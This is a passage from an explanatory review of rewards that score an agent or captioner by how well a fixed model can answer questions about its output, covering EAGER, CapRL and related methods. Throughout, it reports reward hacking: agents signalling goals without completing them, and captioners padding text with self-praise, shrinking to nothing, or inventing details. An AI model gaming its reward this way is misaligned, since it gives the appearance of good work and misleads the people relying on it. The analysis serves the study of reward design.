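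An answerer's results on a test set made from the bot's attempts are a poor predictor of how it will do on the clumsy attempts of an agent that has just started. In terms of the bound, the wider mixture of training attempts helped because it brought the answerer's estimates closer to the true probabilities for the trajectories the agent produces.

The researchers also checked whether the answerer had merely memorised instructions by training one on Sequence-Medium and testing it on instructions it had not seen. It answered 67 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 74 per cent for instructions it had seen, so most of its ability carried over to new combinations of familiar words. The test did not require it to recognise new colours or kinds of object, which it could not name because it chooses its answers from a fixed list.

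### Scoring the whole instruction

The reward can also be based on how well a model reconstructs the entire instruction instead of one word. *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* uses this reward for agents that walk through simulated copies of real buildings. The agents follow directions written by people, averaging 29 words, and succeed if they stop within three metres of the target. The researchers froze the network that reconstructs the directions before training the agent with it.

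The complete system had a success rate of 43.1 per cent in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 35.0 per cent for the best earlier comparable method. A measure that also penalises long detours rose from 28 to 35 per cent. Little of this improvement came from the reconstruction reward. Removing only that reward lowered success by 1.9 percentage points in unfamiliar buildings and did not lower it in familiar ones. The agent already earned a task reward for every step that brought it closer to the target, so it needed extra guidance less than an agent in BabyAI does.

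A second experiment relied much more heavily on the reconstruction score. The agent explored the test buildings with instructions but no targets, so there was no task reward. It made several attempts at each instruction, and the program kept the one from which the frozen network could best reconstruct the words. The agent then learned to imitate that attempt, and its success rate rose to 60.5 per cent. Practising in the test buildings gave it an obvious advantage, but the attempts it copied were selected only by reconstruction score, so the score was a good guide to success in this setting.

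The score was an imperfect measure of success. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent was told to go down some stairs and on to a laundry room, and to wait there. It took the right turns but did not recognise the laundry room and stopped 5.5 metres from the target. This attempt scored 0.54, while an attempt at another instruction that ended exactly at its target scored 0.53. Scores for different instructions are not strictly comparable, but the example shows that a failure at the end can lower the score very little. Most of the roughly 29 words in a typical instruction describe the route, and an agent that follows the route but misses the destination still makes most of them easy to reconstruct.

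By 2023 researchers could build the reconstructing model mostly from existing parts. *FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) connected an existing vision model to an existing language model and trained only a small network between them. The reward is the log probability that the language model gives to the instruction after the video of a simulated robot arm. This is the quantity inside the expectation in Barber and Agakov's bound, up to the base of the logarithm.

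The researchers trained no agent on this reward. They checked whether it ranked correct attempts above altered ones, using about 4,300 attempts for each of seven tasks. The table shows average scores for two of the tasks, where higher (less negative) scores are better. In the plain version, they trained the connecting network only to make the right instruction probable after a successful attempt. In the contrastive version, they also trained it to make the instruction improbable after a spoiled one.

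| Video shown | Put matching objects in a container, plain | The same, contrastive | Rotate an object, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | −0.80 | −1.52 | −4.65 |
| Same attempt played backwards | −1.18 | −77.28 | −4.61 |
| One frame repeated | −1.14 | −44.30 | −4.68 |
| A different attempt | −37.49 | −49.51 | −33.98 |

In the plain version, a still picture scored almost as well as the completed task. The picture shows which objects are on the table, and the researchers note that the length of a video alone can hint at the kind of task. The single blue box poses the same problem, because the model can recover the instruction even though the robot has done nothing.

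Contrastive training appears to solve the problem for the container task, but the spoiled attempts used in training were reversed videos and repeated frames, like those in the test. The test therefore shows that the network learned to reject the kinds of failure it was trained on, but not how the reward would score an agent that failed in a new way. On the rotation task, even contrastive training made no difference, and the reward could not distinguish turning an object from leaving it alone.

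Rewards based on questions need not concern the goal. *Ask & Explore* (Kaur, Jiang and Liang, 2021) has an agent push five coloured balls around a simulated table and rewards it whenever the answer to a question such as "are there any blue spheres behind the cyan ball?" changes. Kaur and colleagues call this curiosity. The later bonus of Guo and colleagues works the same way.

Rewarding the agent for changing answers helped when the task reward was very rare. The agent had to line up all five balls in a set order of colours, and over three runs it did much better than plain PPO and two standard curiosity methods, which made little progress. On an easier task, placing one ball in a given position relative to another, plain PPO beat every curiosity method. When the researchers removed the task reward from the ordering task, no method succeeded. The reward for changing answers led the agent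 to try more arrangements of the balls, but only the task reward identified the right one.

Kaur and colleagues also foresaw that an agent might learn to flip one answer back and forth. Their program replaces a question if its answer changes more often than a set limit, because the agent may be exploiting it. This differs from EAGER, which removes a question because the agent has already shown the answer.

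### Revealing a goal and achieving it

All the rewards above that concern the goal share a weakness that follows from the definition of mutual information. Because the agent has read the instruction, it can make the instruction recoverable from its behaviour without carrying it out.

An agent might go to the green box when the instruction says "blue" and to the blue box when it says "green", but otherwise follow instructions. Anyone who knows about the swap can always work out the instructed colour from the trajectory. The mutual information between goal and trajectory is therefore as high as for an obedient agent, even though this agent fails every instruction that mentions a blue or green box. Mutual information measures how well an observer can tell the goals apart, so swapping their names doesn't change it. An agent could also signal the colour without going near a box, for example by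 turning on the spot once for red and twice for blue.

The answerer connects the word "blue" to blue boxes. EAGER's answerer was trained on successful attempts and then kept fixed, so the agent has to indicate the answer through the same kind of behaviour as in those examples. If the agent goes to the green box, the answerer returns "green" or "no answer", and the agent gets no reward for that question. Turning on the spot doesn't indicate "blue" either. The bound in such a system may be loose because the answerer misses some of the information in the behaviour, but this includes private signals that nobody wants to reward.

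Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a case in which a fixed decoder makes revealing the goal the same as reaching it. The goal is a position z, and the decoder guesses it from the agent's position s using a bell curve of fixed width centred on s. The logarithm of that curve is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between z and s, so the agent maximises it by moving as close as possible to the goal. Choi and colleagues note that this gives a very loose bound on the information but a stable reward that is known to produce useful behaviour.

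The position of a point is a much simpler goal than "put the red ball next to the blue box", and nobody can write such a decoder by hand for instructions. Carta and colleagues propose, for future work, letting the answerer learn alongside the agent. The answerer would then need no demonstrations and would adapt to the agent's behaviour. Barber and Agakov's algorithm similarly improves the encoder and the decoder in turn. This is ideal for communication, because a sender and a receiver may agree on any code that works.

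Training an agent and an answerer together may not preserve the meaning an instruction already has. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a policy and a decoder together to see what skills an agent would discover without a task reward. The policy received a random label, and the decoder had to recover it from the trajectory. The labels had no meaning until training gave them one. If the labels were instructions, the agent could respond to "red" with any movement that the answerer had learned to read as "red", and both networks would score well.

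Achiam and colleagues hid the agent's raw actions from the decoder, because the agent could otherwise have signalled the label directly and ignored its surroundings. EAGER's answerer does receive the actions, which are useful evidence of what the agent did because the answerer is frozen. If the agent and answerer were trained jointly, the agent could learn to signal answers through its actions. A single action could be enough to signal a colour, since BabyAI has six basic actions and six colours.

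A decoder's success is weak evidence about the behaviour it reads, even without a deliberate code. In a simple two-dimensional world, Choi and colleagues found that a flexible decoder trained jointly with a policy could name the right label more than 90 per cent of the time by fitting the irregularities of nearly random movement. Achiam and colleagues' method produced natural finger movements in a simulated hand but no natural crawling or walking in a simulated humanoid, which they took as evidence that information alone can be a poor guide to what people would consider useful.

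Freezing the answerer prevents the two networks from learning a private code together, but the agent can still learn behaviour that the fixed answerer misinterprets. EAGER's answerer was trained only on successful attempts, so its training data contained no examples of an agent picking up the right ball, carrying it to the right box and failing to put it down.

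## EAGER's safeguards and where they stop

Carta and colleagues tried to stop the agent from collecting bonuses instead of doing the task. They trained the answerer to withhold answers from unsuitable attempts, subtracted the bonuses whenever an attempt succeeded, and limited the size of each bonus. These measures protect against the problem, but less than the paper suggests, and two of them work only because BabyAI provides a reliable task reward.

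### A check for guessing

Carta and colleagues write that pre-training the answerer on successful trajectories "prevents reward hacking". They reason that if an agent completes parts of the instruction without meaningfully attempting the whole, the answerer will return "no answer" and the agent will get no reward.

This cannot be quite right, because EAGER has to reward unfinished attempts. A bonus that came only with success would be as rare as the task reward. The answerer would also have to accept an agent that has picked up the red ball if it is about to carry it to the blue box, and reject it if it will do nothing more, even though the trajectory so far may be identical in both cases.

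That result is useful evidence about guessing, but weak evidence about what happens when training searches for behaviour that the answerer misreads. Zero cases in a hundred is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Suppose the answerer misreads one attempt in ten thousand. A sample of a hundred would miss this 99 times out of 100. But on Sequence-Medium the agent trained for more than 650 million frames with at most 512 steps per attempt, which makes at least 1.2 million attempts. The answerer would misread more than a hundred of them, and each time the bonus would make the same behaviour more likely.

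The check also tested for answers given before the agent had done anything. An agent that exploits the answerer would do so later, by acting in a way that resembles a successful attempt. The mismatched questions in the answerer's training data are of limited help here, because they too were paired with successful attempts and never with near misses.

A more demanding test would be to train an agent on the answerer's bonuses alone and track both its score and its true success rate, as Gao and colleagues did with their proxy and gold rewards. Carta and colleagues report no such experiment. In all their runs the agent also received the task reward, so the good results show that the whole system works, but they don't show that the answerer is hard to exploit.

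### Taking the bonuses back

The subtraction has a firmer basis. Let bₜ be the bonus at step t and N the step at which the agent succeeds. The reward at that last step becomes

r′_N = r_N − Σ γ^(t−N) bₜ

where the sum covers all earlier steps. (The program also takes back any bonus earned on the last step itself.) The exponent t − N is negative, so the program charges more for an early bonus than it originally paid. This makes up for discounting. The return of the whole attempt is then

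Σ γᵗbₜ + γᴺ(r_N − Σ γ^(t−N) bₜ) = Σ γᵗbₜ + γᴺr_N − Σ γᵗbₜ = γᴺr_N

which is exactly what it would have been with no bonuses at all.

In the example attempt with the red ball, the agent received bonuses of 1.44, 1.20 and 1.68 at steps 12, 13 and 27, and succeeded at step 31. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the program subtracts 1.74, 1.44 and 1.75 for these bonuses at the last step. The reward at that step is therefore 15.64 − 4.93 = 10.71, and the return is 11.45 with or without the bonuses.

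Among successful attempts, the agent therefore gains nothing by making its behaviour easier for the answerer to interpret, and a faster success always earns more reward than a slower one. The bonuses guide the agent while it is failing, but once it succeeds reliably they no longer affect which attempts score higher.

Carta and colleagues tested the subtraction by leaving it out on PutNextTo-Local. The agent learned faster at first because it received more reward, but it ended up in a local optimum. They attribute this to the bonuses' influence on the final policy, and the settings make that plausible. Around step 30, one extra step reduces the agent's return by roughly 0.3 through lower task reward and discounting. With λ at 2.4, a one-step detour would make up for that loss if it raised the answerer's confidence in a single answer by 13 percentage points.

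### How large a bonus may be

EAGER does not subtract the bonuses from failed attempts, a choice it inherited from ELLA, the method it was built to improve on. Mirchandani and colleagues note that subtracting them from every attempt would also be safe in theory, but every failed attempt would then have a return of zero, and the agent would lose the guidance the bonuses were meant to provide.

To keep failures from becoming attractive, Carta and colleagues limit λ, the constant that sets the size of a bonus. An agent that fails can earn at most λk, where k is the number of questions. The least it can earn by succeeding is γᴴr_H, the discounted reward for finishing on the last permitted step H. Every success therefore beats every failure if

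λ < γᴴr_H / k

For "put the red ball next to the blue box", k is 4 and H is 128. The task reward at the last step is 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2, and 0.99¹²⁸ is about 0.276, so the limit is 0.276 × 2 / 4, or about 0.138.

The researchers replaced H with a smaller number N, assuming that a fully trained agent needs at most N steps. With N = 40, the task reward is 14.4 and the formula gives 2.4, the value they actually used. They did the same for the other tasks.

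| Task | Questions (at most) | Step limit H | Assumed worst case N | λ used | λ allowed with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutNextTo-Local | 4 | 128 | 40 | 2.4 | 0.138 |
| PutNextTo-Medium | 4 | 256 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.038 |
| Unlock-Medium | 2 | 128 | 40 | 4.8 | 0.276 |
| Sequence-Medium | 9 | 512 | 185 | 0.23 | 0.0013 |

The bonuses were thus between 17 and almost 180 times larger than the cautious limit allows. The looser assumption permits a higher λ and faster learning, as the paper acknowledges, but also weakens the guarantee. A failure still earns less than a success by the fully trained agent, but it may earn more than a slow success, which is the kind an agent is likely to achieve first.

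With the published settings, finishing the task can reduce the agent's total reward. Suppose that in the example attempt the agent still answers three questions by step 27, but then wanders and puts the ball down only at step 110. By then the task reward has fallen to 4.5 and the deduction for the three bonuses has grown to 10.9, so the reward for the final step is −6.4. If the agent had held the ball until time ran out, it would have kept its bonuses. In this example, the final reward is negative if the agent finishes after step 83. EAGER's agents still learned the task, perhaps because enough of their early successes came before that point.

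Mirchandani and colleagues tried several values of λ for ELLA on the one-room version of the task, which has 36 possible simple instructions and therefore a much lower limit per bonus. The fully cautious value, 0.015, was safe without further assumptions but barely affected learning. Assuming that the best policy needs fewer than 100 steps gave 0.05, and assuming 40 steps gave 0.25. The intermediate values helped, and Mirchandani and colleagues used 0.25 for their main results on this task. Values chosen to be far above the limit distracted the agent from the task and made learning unstable.

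The limit also depends on the task reward being zero until the agent succeeds. When Carta and colleagues added RIDE's bonus for changing the surroundings, this condition no longer held, and they had to choose both weights by hand. The same would happen in any environment that gives rewards before the agent succeeds.

### When success depends on chance

Even the cautious limit compares only single attempts, but training maximises the average reward over many. A policy can therefore raise its average by earning more reward on attempts that fail.

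Suppose that a success returns 0.14, a failure with every question answered returns 0.13, and a failure with none answered returns 0. Every success beats every failure, as the limit requires. Now compare two policies:

- The first succeeds 40 per cent of the time and has every question answered when it fails. Its average return is 0.4 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.13 = 0.134.
- The second succeeds 50 per cent of the time and has no questions answered when it fails. Its average return is 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07.

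Training would strongly favour the policy that succeeds less often. If the second policy's failures left the questions unanswered, it would have to succeed almost 96 per cent of the time for training to favour the two equally.

For example, one robot might grip the ball loosely, carry it straight to the box and usually drop it just short of the target. Another might spend longer securing its grip and succeed more often, but run out of time before reaching anything in the attempts that fail.

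Carta and colleagues claim that EAGER's bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but they rely on a proof in the ELLA paper that does not cover this case. Mirchandani and colleagues consider a state from which the agent needs at least k steps to solve the task, and compare a policy that solves it with one that only collects bonuses. The best return from solving the task is γᵏR_max, the full reward discounted by k steps, with no term for the probability of success. A policy that tries to solve the task and succeeds four times in ten fits neither case, so the proof does not establish how it ranks.

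The example therefore doesn't refute the proof, which holds where the best policy is certain to succeed. BabyAI nearly meets this condition because actions there have predictable effects. But the agent sees only part of the grid and has to decide where to search before it knows where the objects are. The same search order finds the ball quickly in one room and too late in another, and from the agent's position this is chance. Mirchandani and colleagues call the extension to partly visible environments straightforward. Although the notation extends easily, it isn't obvious that the guarantee still holds.

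A smaller λ reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose the second policy's rival succeeds 49 per cent of the time instead of 40. For the better policy to receive more reward on average, the reward for a failed episode in which every question is answered must be less than about 0.003, one fiftieth of the reward for success. The closer the two success rates, the smaller the bonus has to be, and a designer does not know in advance how close they are.

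### Charging failures as well

The direct fix is to subtract the bonuses from every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. In the example, failed attempts in which questions were answered would then return 0. The first policy would average 0.056 and the second 0.07, so training would correctly favour the second.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues proved in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that this works in general. Their method gives bonuses as usual until the last step of an attempt, then subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting as in EAGER. The set of optimal policies stays the same in expectation, and therefore also when success depends on chance, as long as no bonus depends on what the agent does after receiving it. EAGER's bonuses meet this condition because the answerer is fixed and sees only the trajectory so far.

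Mirchandani and colleagues had feared that such a rule would take away the agent's guidance, and results from Forbes and colleagues suggest that this concern was reasonable. Forbes and colleagues trained PPO agents in MiniGrid, the grid world on which BabyAI is built, to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agents received a bonus for visiting positions they had rarely visited during the attempt. The table shows the average length of an attempt at the end of training. Lower is better, and values near 635 mean that the agent almost never reached the goal.

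| Treatment of the bonuses | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995, smaller bonus | γ = 0.995, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Paid and never taken back | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| All taken back at the end | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Average bonus removed, rest taken back at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Each taken back ten steps later | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

When the agent could keep its bonuses, it dawdled, taking over 60 steps on a task that needs fewer than 40. Deducting all the bonuses at the end removed the incentive to dawdle, but in two of the three settings the agent did no better than one without bonuses. Forbes and colleagues explain that a large deduction on the last step can teach the agent to treat everything near the end of an attempt as bad, including the goal. Subtracting the average bonus first makes the deduction smaller. Deducting each bonus after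 ten steps worked best here and also preserves the optimal policies.

The learning algorithm also matters. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) explains why potential-based shaping can stop helping with PPO. PPO usually evaluates an action by the rewards over many following steps, and over that many steps the bonuses largely cancel. EAGER's agents also trained with PPO, so if the program had subtracted reward after failures too, much of the guidance might have cancelled. The MiniGrid results show that the cancellation need not be complete.

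Long attempts create a further difficulty, because the amount subtracted at the end must grow with the attempt's length to offset discounting. In a 128-step attempt, a bonus from the first step must be multiplied by about 3.6 before it is subtracted. For the 512 steps of Sequence-Medium the factor is about 170, so an early bonus of 0.2 would mean subtracting 34, more than the largest possible task reward. EAGER mostly avoids this problem because it subtracts bonuses only from successful attempts, which tend to be short.

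Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, ran into this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare and attempts can be very long. Their bonus rewarded unfamiliar screens. When they subtracted the whole bonus at the end of an attempt, the agent never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but not as well as letting the agent keep it. They also tried shrinking the bonus steadily to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its performance fell rapidly as the bonus ran out and didn't recover.

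Their own method leaves most bonuses alone and corrects only those that would change the agent's choice. It estimates the future task reward and the future bonuses separately. If an action is worse than the policy's average by task reward, but the bonuses would make it look at least as good, the method lowers the bonus until it no longer does. If an action is at least as good as the average by task reward, but the bonuses make it look worse, the method raises the bonus. In the example with the two policies, it would correct the bonuses for answered failures just enough to rank the policies correctly.

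All versions of this method outperformed the earlier ones that preserve the optimal policy. The best version, which phased in the corrections as the estimates improved, also beat the uncorrected bonus (20 runs each, p = 0.038). Forbes and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if the estimates are exact and the learning algorithm settles only on policies that no small change would improve. In practice, neural networks produce the estimates, so the guarantee is approximate. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can keep useful bonuses throughout training without being drawn away from the task, which neither EAGER's limit nor a blanket penalty achieves reliably.

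### Without a task reward

All of these corrections need a task reward. EAGER's program subtracts the bonuses when the environment signals success, and the limit on λ depends on how the bonuses compare with the reward for success. The more recent method also needs an estimate of future task reward for each action. In BabyAI, a program checks without error whether the ball is next to the box.

Many instructions have no automatic check for success. Nobody has written a program that can tell whether a robot has tidied a kitchen, for example, which is why a question-based reward is attractive. But if the environment never reports success, EAGER never subtracts the bonuses, and its limit on them has no success reward to be set against. The designer could use the answerer to detect success, counting an attempt as complete once the agent has answered every question. Subtracting the bonuses then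 would leave a completed attempt with no reward, while an incomplete one would keep its bonuses.

Without the task reward, the agent is rewarded only by the sum of the bonuses, and the answerer alone defines success. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) calls this reward replacement and distinguishes it from shaping, which adds to the task reward. The theorems about unchanged optimal policies apply to shaping, so a replacement reward needs its own proof that its best policies are also best at the intended task. For a learned answerer, nobody can give that proof without knowing how the answerer responds to every trajectory the agent might produce.

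The loss is easiest to see with instructions that specify an order, because EAGER's questions don't cover order. An agent told to move the blue key before opening the grey door can do the reverse and still provide evidence for every answer. A task reward limits the damage, because the attempt earns bonuses but not the much larger reward for completing the task quickly. If the bonuses were the only reward, the two orders could score the same, and training would favour whichever was quicker or easier for the answerer to read. Researchers have measured the harm from ignoring order in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent can carry out parts of an instruction in the wrong order and still be rewarded for them.

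## Summaries and captions scored by what a reader can answer from them

EAGER's answerer has to interpret an agent's movements. When the trained model produces text instead, any competent language model can be the answerer, and researchers have trained models this way to summarise articles or describe images. As in EAGER, a program generates questions and rewards the trained model when the answerer gets them right. The questions come from the article or image rather than an instruction, and the answerer sees only the summary or description.

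### An early test with human judges

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained a news summariser this way in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, two years before QuestEval. They masked the names in an article's sentences and had a question-answering model look for the missing names in the summary. The reward combined the accuracy and confidence of the model's answers with ROUGE, an older measure based on shared word sequences.

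Three English speakers scored summaries of 50 articles for readability and relevance, each out of ten. A summariser trained only to imitate human summaries scored 7.07 for readability and 5.82 for relevance. Adding ROUGE alone as a reward gave the highest scores on two of the three versions of ROUGE, but readability fell to 2.14 because the summaries tended to start sensibly and drift into nonsense. Compared with imitation alone, the question-based reward raised relevance to 6.21 and barely changed readability, which was 6.96.

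That result depended on the weights, which Scialom and colleagues had fitted to earlier human ratings. With equal weights, relevance was 6.34 but readability fell to 5.94. The two summarisers scored almost the same on the fitted formula, 136.40 and 136.43, although human readers rated them a full point apart. For both, half of the training objective was to imitate human summaries, which presumably helped to keep them readable.

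### How CapRL rewards a caption

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, applied the idea to images. Other models learn to see partly from pairs of images and captions, so a captioner that describes everything in a picture is valuable. Theirs started as a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. A much larger vision-language model looks at each image and writes five multiple-choice questions with answers.
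2. A small vision-language model tries each question four times with the image and four times without it. The program keeps the questions that the model tends to get right with the image and wrong without it.
3. The captioner, which never sees the questions, writes several captions for the image.
4. A small language model reads one caption and answers questions about the image. The program shuffles the options each time, because the model favours certain positions in the list.
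5. The caption's reward is the share of correct answers. Training then makes captions that beat the average for their image more likely.

As a formula, the reward for a caption c is

R(c) = (1/N) Σ 1[the answer to qₖ, given c, is correct]

where the program draws the N questions qₖ at random, with repeats, from those kept for the image.

The second step rejects questions that the language model can answer correctly whatever the caption contains, because the wording or general knowledge reveals the answer. The room with only one box has the same problem. Captioners trained on the rejected questions scored 1.1 points lower on average than captioners trained on the kept ones. About 75,000 images remained after filtering.

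Suppose a photograph shows a dog leaping for a red frisbee on a beach while two bareheaded children watch in front of a tent. The captioner writes, "A dog leaps for a red frisbee on a beach while three children in straw hats look on." The three questions below are invented, and each has four options.

| Question | Right answer | What the caption offers | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the frisbee? | red | "a red frisbee" | 1 |
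| How many children are watching? | two | "three children" | 0 |
| What is behind the children? | a tent | nothing, so the answerer guesses | 0.25 |

The average is about 0.42. Mentioning the tent would raise it to 0.67. Removing the false mention of straw hats would not change it, because no question asks about them.

The example also shows when guessing raises the captioner's score. Suppose the captioner has a probability p of being right about a detail. If a question covers the detail, stating it scores p on average and omitting it scores 0.25. If no question covers it, the score is the same either way. The captioner therefore gains by stating any detail it is more than 25% likely to get right. EAGER's answerer can return "no answer", but a multiple-choice test with no penalty for errors does not reward caution.

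### What the captions were good for

Xing and colleagues first tested the captions the same way they had trained the captioner, using questions from eleven existing benchmarks. The average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3 per cent, level with that of a 72-billion-parameter captioner. Scores on infographics rose from 40.2 to 64.8, but those on one set of mathematical problems rose only from 22.6 to 23.4.

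Because this test has the same form as the reward, it misses the same flaws. A second experiment gives more independent evidence. The researchers trained new vision-language models on a million of the captions, then tested them on questions with the images provided. These models averaged 59.7 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for models trained on the better of two established caption collections and 55.5 for models that skipped this stage of training. CapRL's captions still led by two to three points when the researchers compared captions of the same images, so they were better training data.

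One question per image worked almost as well as three. With 20,000 images, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 48.0 with one question each and to 48.5 with three. This makes sense if the captioner can't predict the question, since its captions then need to cover whatever might be asked.

The obvious alternative is to show a model the image and the caption and let it grade the caption. Xing and colleagues tried two such judges, both small:

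- The first had learned from short captions and preferred them. The captions shrank until the captioner wrote nothing but ":description", and its benchmark average fell to 38.4.
- The second preferred long captions. The captioner learned to pad its text with irrelevant passages, including repeated assurances that the caption was of high quality. Its average was 42.5, better than before training but well below CapRL's.

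Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from such judges are fundamentally unreliable. Two judges of about 3 billion parameters are weak evidence for such a general claim, and later captioning models have learned successfully from stronger judges with narrower tasks. The comparison still shows that an overall grade can be much easier to exploit than a set of hidden questions.

### Longer captions

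A longer caption can earn an undeserved reward from CapRL, because each extra sentence may happen to answer a question and none lowers the score. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video in *CapRL++* and found that captions kept growing during training. More than 30 per cent became so long that the program cut them off.

They added a reward for staying within a budget. For a caption of L tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

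- 1 if L is at most 2,048
- 1 − (L − 2,048)/1,024 if L is between 2,048 and 3,072
- 0 if L is greater than 3,072

A caption of 2,560 tokens thus gets half of this reward. Caption lengths stabilised, the captioner produced its training captions about 9 per cent faster, and the shorter captions did about as well on video benchmarks, so much of the extra text had been redundant. But 2,048 tokens is still very long for a caption, and the penalty does not depend on whether the text is true.

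Yang and colleagues compared the video captioner's captions with detailed reference descriptions. They measured recall, the share of the reference's content that the caption covers, and precision, the share of the caption's content that the judging model accepts.

| Test | Recall before and after | Precision before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Events in short videos | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| Actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
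| Objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Recall rose sharply on all three tests, but precision fell by 7 to 11 points, even with the length penalty. Yang and colleagues point out that some of the rejected details may be correct but missing from the references. They also acknowledge that longer captions contain more small errors and occasional invented details.

### Statements that no question covers

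For images, the evidence on accuracy is less clear. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted a captioner's reward and the correctness of its captions during training. In the later stages, the reward kept rising while correctness dropped markedly, much as the proxy and gold scores separated in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Tang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the captioner learns to answer the questions while inventing details that the questions don't cover.

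The finished CapRL model, however, was only slightly less accurate than the model it started from, with 66.9 per cent of claims correct compared with 67.8 per cent. On a different test, Yang and colleagues found a slight improvement in factuality, from 79.3 to 80.5, and a large one in coverage, from 59.3 to 73.7.

These figures are shares, so they don't reflect how much longer the captions had become. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, measured an average length of 403 for CapRL's captions against 131 for the original model's. If a caption grows from ten claims to thirty and two thirds of them are true in both cases, someone who relies on it has to deal with about ten false claims instead of three.

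Ye and colleagues print one such caption, for a photograph of a pigeon on a statue's head. A human description of the photograph mentions a stone hand reaching towards the bird from the left. In CapRL's caption, the hand wears gloves and probably belongs to a gardener who is feeding the pigeon or pointing at it. The caption also describes a possible birthmark on the statue and black spots on its arm that may be insects. A question about the bird's colour would not test any of these details.

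*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) tested six models and found that unsupported statements were most common in the middle of long captions, where the models add fine detail. Long descriptions written by people had almost none there, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

### Paying for correctness as well

Tang and colleagues' remedy is to check the caption against the image as well as the image against the caption. If B_x is the set of facts in the image and B_y the set of facts asserted in the caption, then

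completeness = |B_x ∩ B_y| / |B_x|

correctness = |B_x ∩ B_y| / |B_y|

Completeness and correctness correspond to QuestEval's recall and precision, with an image as the source. Nobody can list all the facts in an image, so the researchers approximate completeness with questions, as CapRL does. Four models together write about ten varied questions per image. For correctness, the program splits the caption into up to five short claims, and a vision-language model scores each one against the image. The total reward is α times completeness plus 1 − α times correctness, with α = 0.05. This gives correctness 95 per cent of the weight, although the paper's reason for choosing a low α, that hallucinations are sparse, would better support a high one.

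The next table compares the rewards on two kinds of image. "Answered" is the percentage of questions a model could answer from the captions, and "correct" is the score for how true the captions' claims are.

| Reward | Charts: answered | Charts: correct | Images of text: answered | Images of text: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
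| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On images of text, rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy by about one point but lowered the score for answered questions by almost ten. Rewarding both correctness and completeness improved all four scores. Rewarding completeness alone didn't reduce accuracy on charts, and reduced it by only 0.4 points on images of text. The table is therefore better evidence for using both rewards than for the claim that rewarding answered questions alone makes captions less truthful.

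Ye and colleagues dropped the questions. In their system, a commercial language model divides the caption into claims and checks them. One reward is the share of claims that are true, a second is the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covers, and a third is for clear, fluent writing. They compared the result with CapRL, starting from the same model. The table's third column comes from a judge that compares captions in pairs, and a higher score means the judge chose the model's captions more often.

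| Captioner | Useful for answering questions | Preferred by a judge | Correct and complete | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0 | −34.0 | 43.3 | 131 |
| CapRL | 82.6 | −50.6 | 48.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL | 75.0 | −3.8 | 50.8 | 175 |

BalCapRL's captions were shorter than CapRL's and the judge rated them far better, but they kept less than half of CapRL's gain in usefulness. BalCapRL also needs a reference caption for every image, which CapRL does not.

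The new rewards could be exploited too. At first, a claim only had to be true to earn credit, and the captioner filled its text with remarks that nobody could refute. Its description of three stone blocks praised their balance and harmony and the calm they evoked. Ye and colleagues therefore count a claim only if a person could point to what it describes in the picture. Without this rule, the captions' score for usefulness in answering questions fell to 63.5, below that of the original model. However, the rule also denies credit to sensible inferences from what the picture shows.

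The easiest way for a captioner to avoid false claims is to write less. Without a limit on length, BalCapRL's captions shrank to an average length of 81. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that captions also became short and cautious when the reward was a single overall score. Ye and colleagues responded by giving the reward for good writing only when a caption is between half and twice the length of its reference. An upper limit alone did not stop the shrinking, and raising that limit to five times the reference length let the average grow to 355.

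Another approach makes the answer depend on more of the caption. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe charts of measurements over time, about which current models cannot reliably write good questions. A language model reads the description and has to pick the charted series from four candidates. The three wrong ones are real series with a similar average, spread, minimum and maximum. A made-up value can therefore lead the language model to the wrong series, even though nobody wrote a question about that value. A false detail that fits none of the four may still have little effect on the score.

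The wrong series need to be made as carefully as CapRL's questions. When Zhang and colleagues made them by shuffling or reversing the right series, the language model picked the right one 72.5 per cent of the time without reading any description, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

### The same gaps in an agent's behaviour

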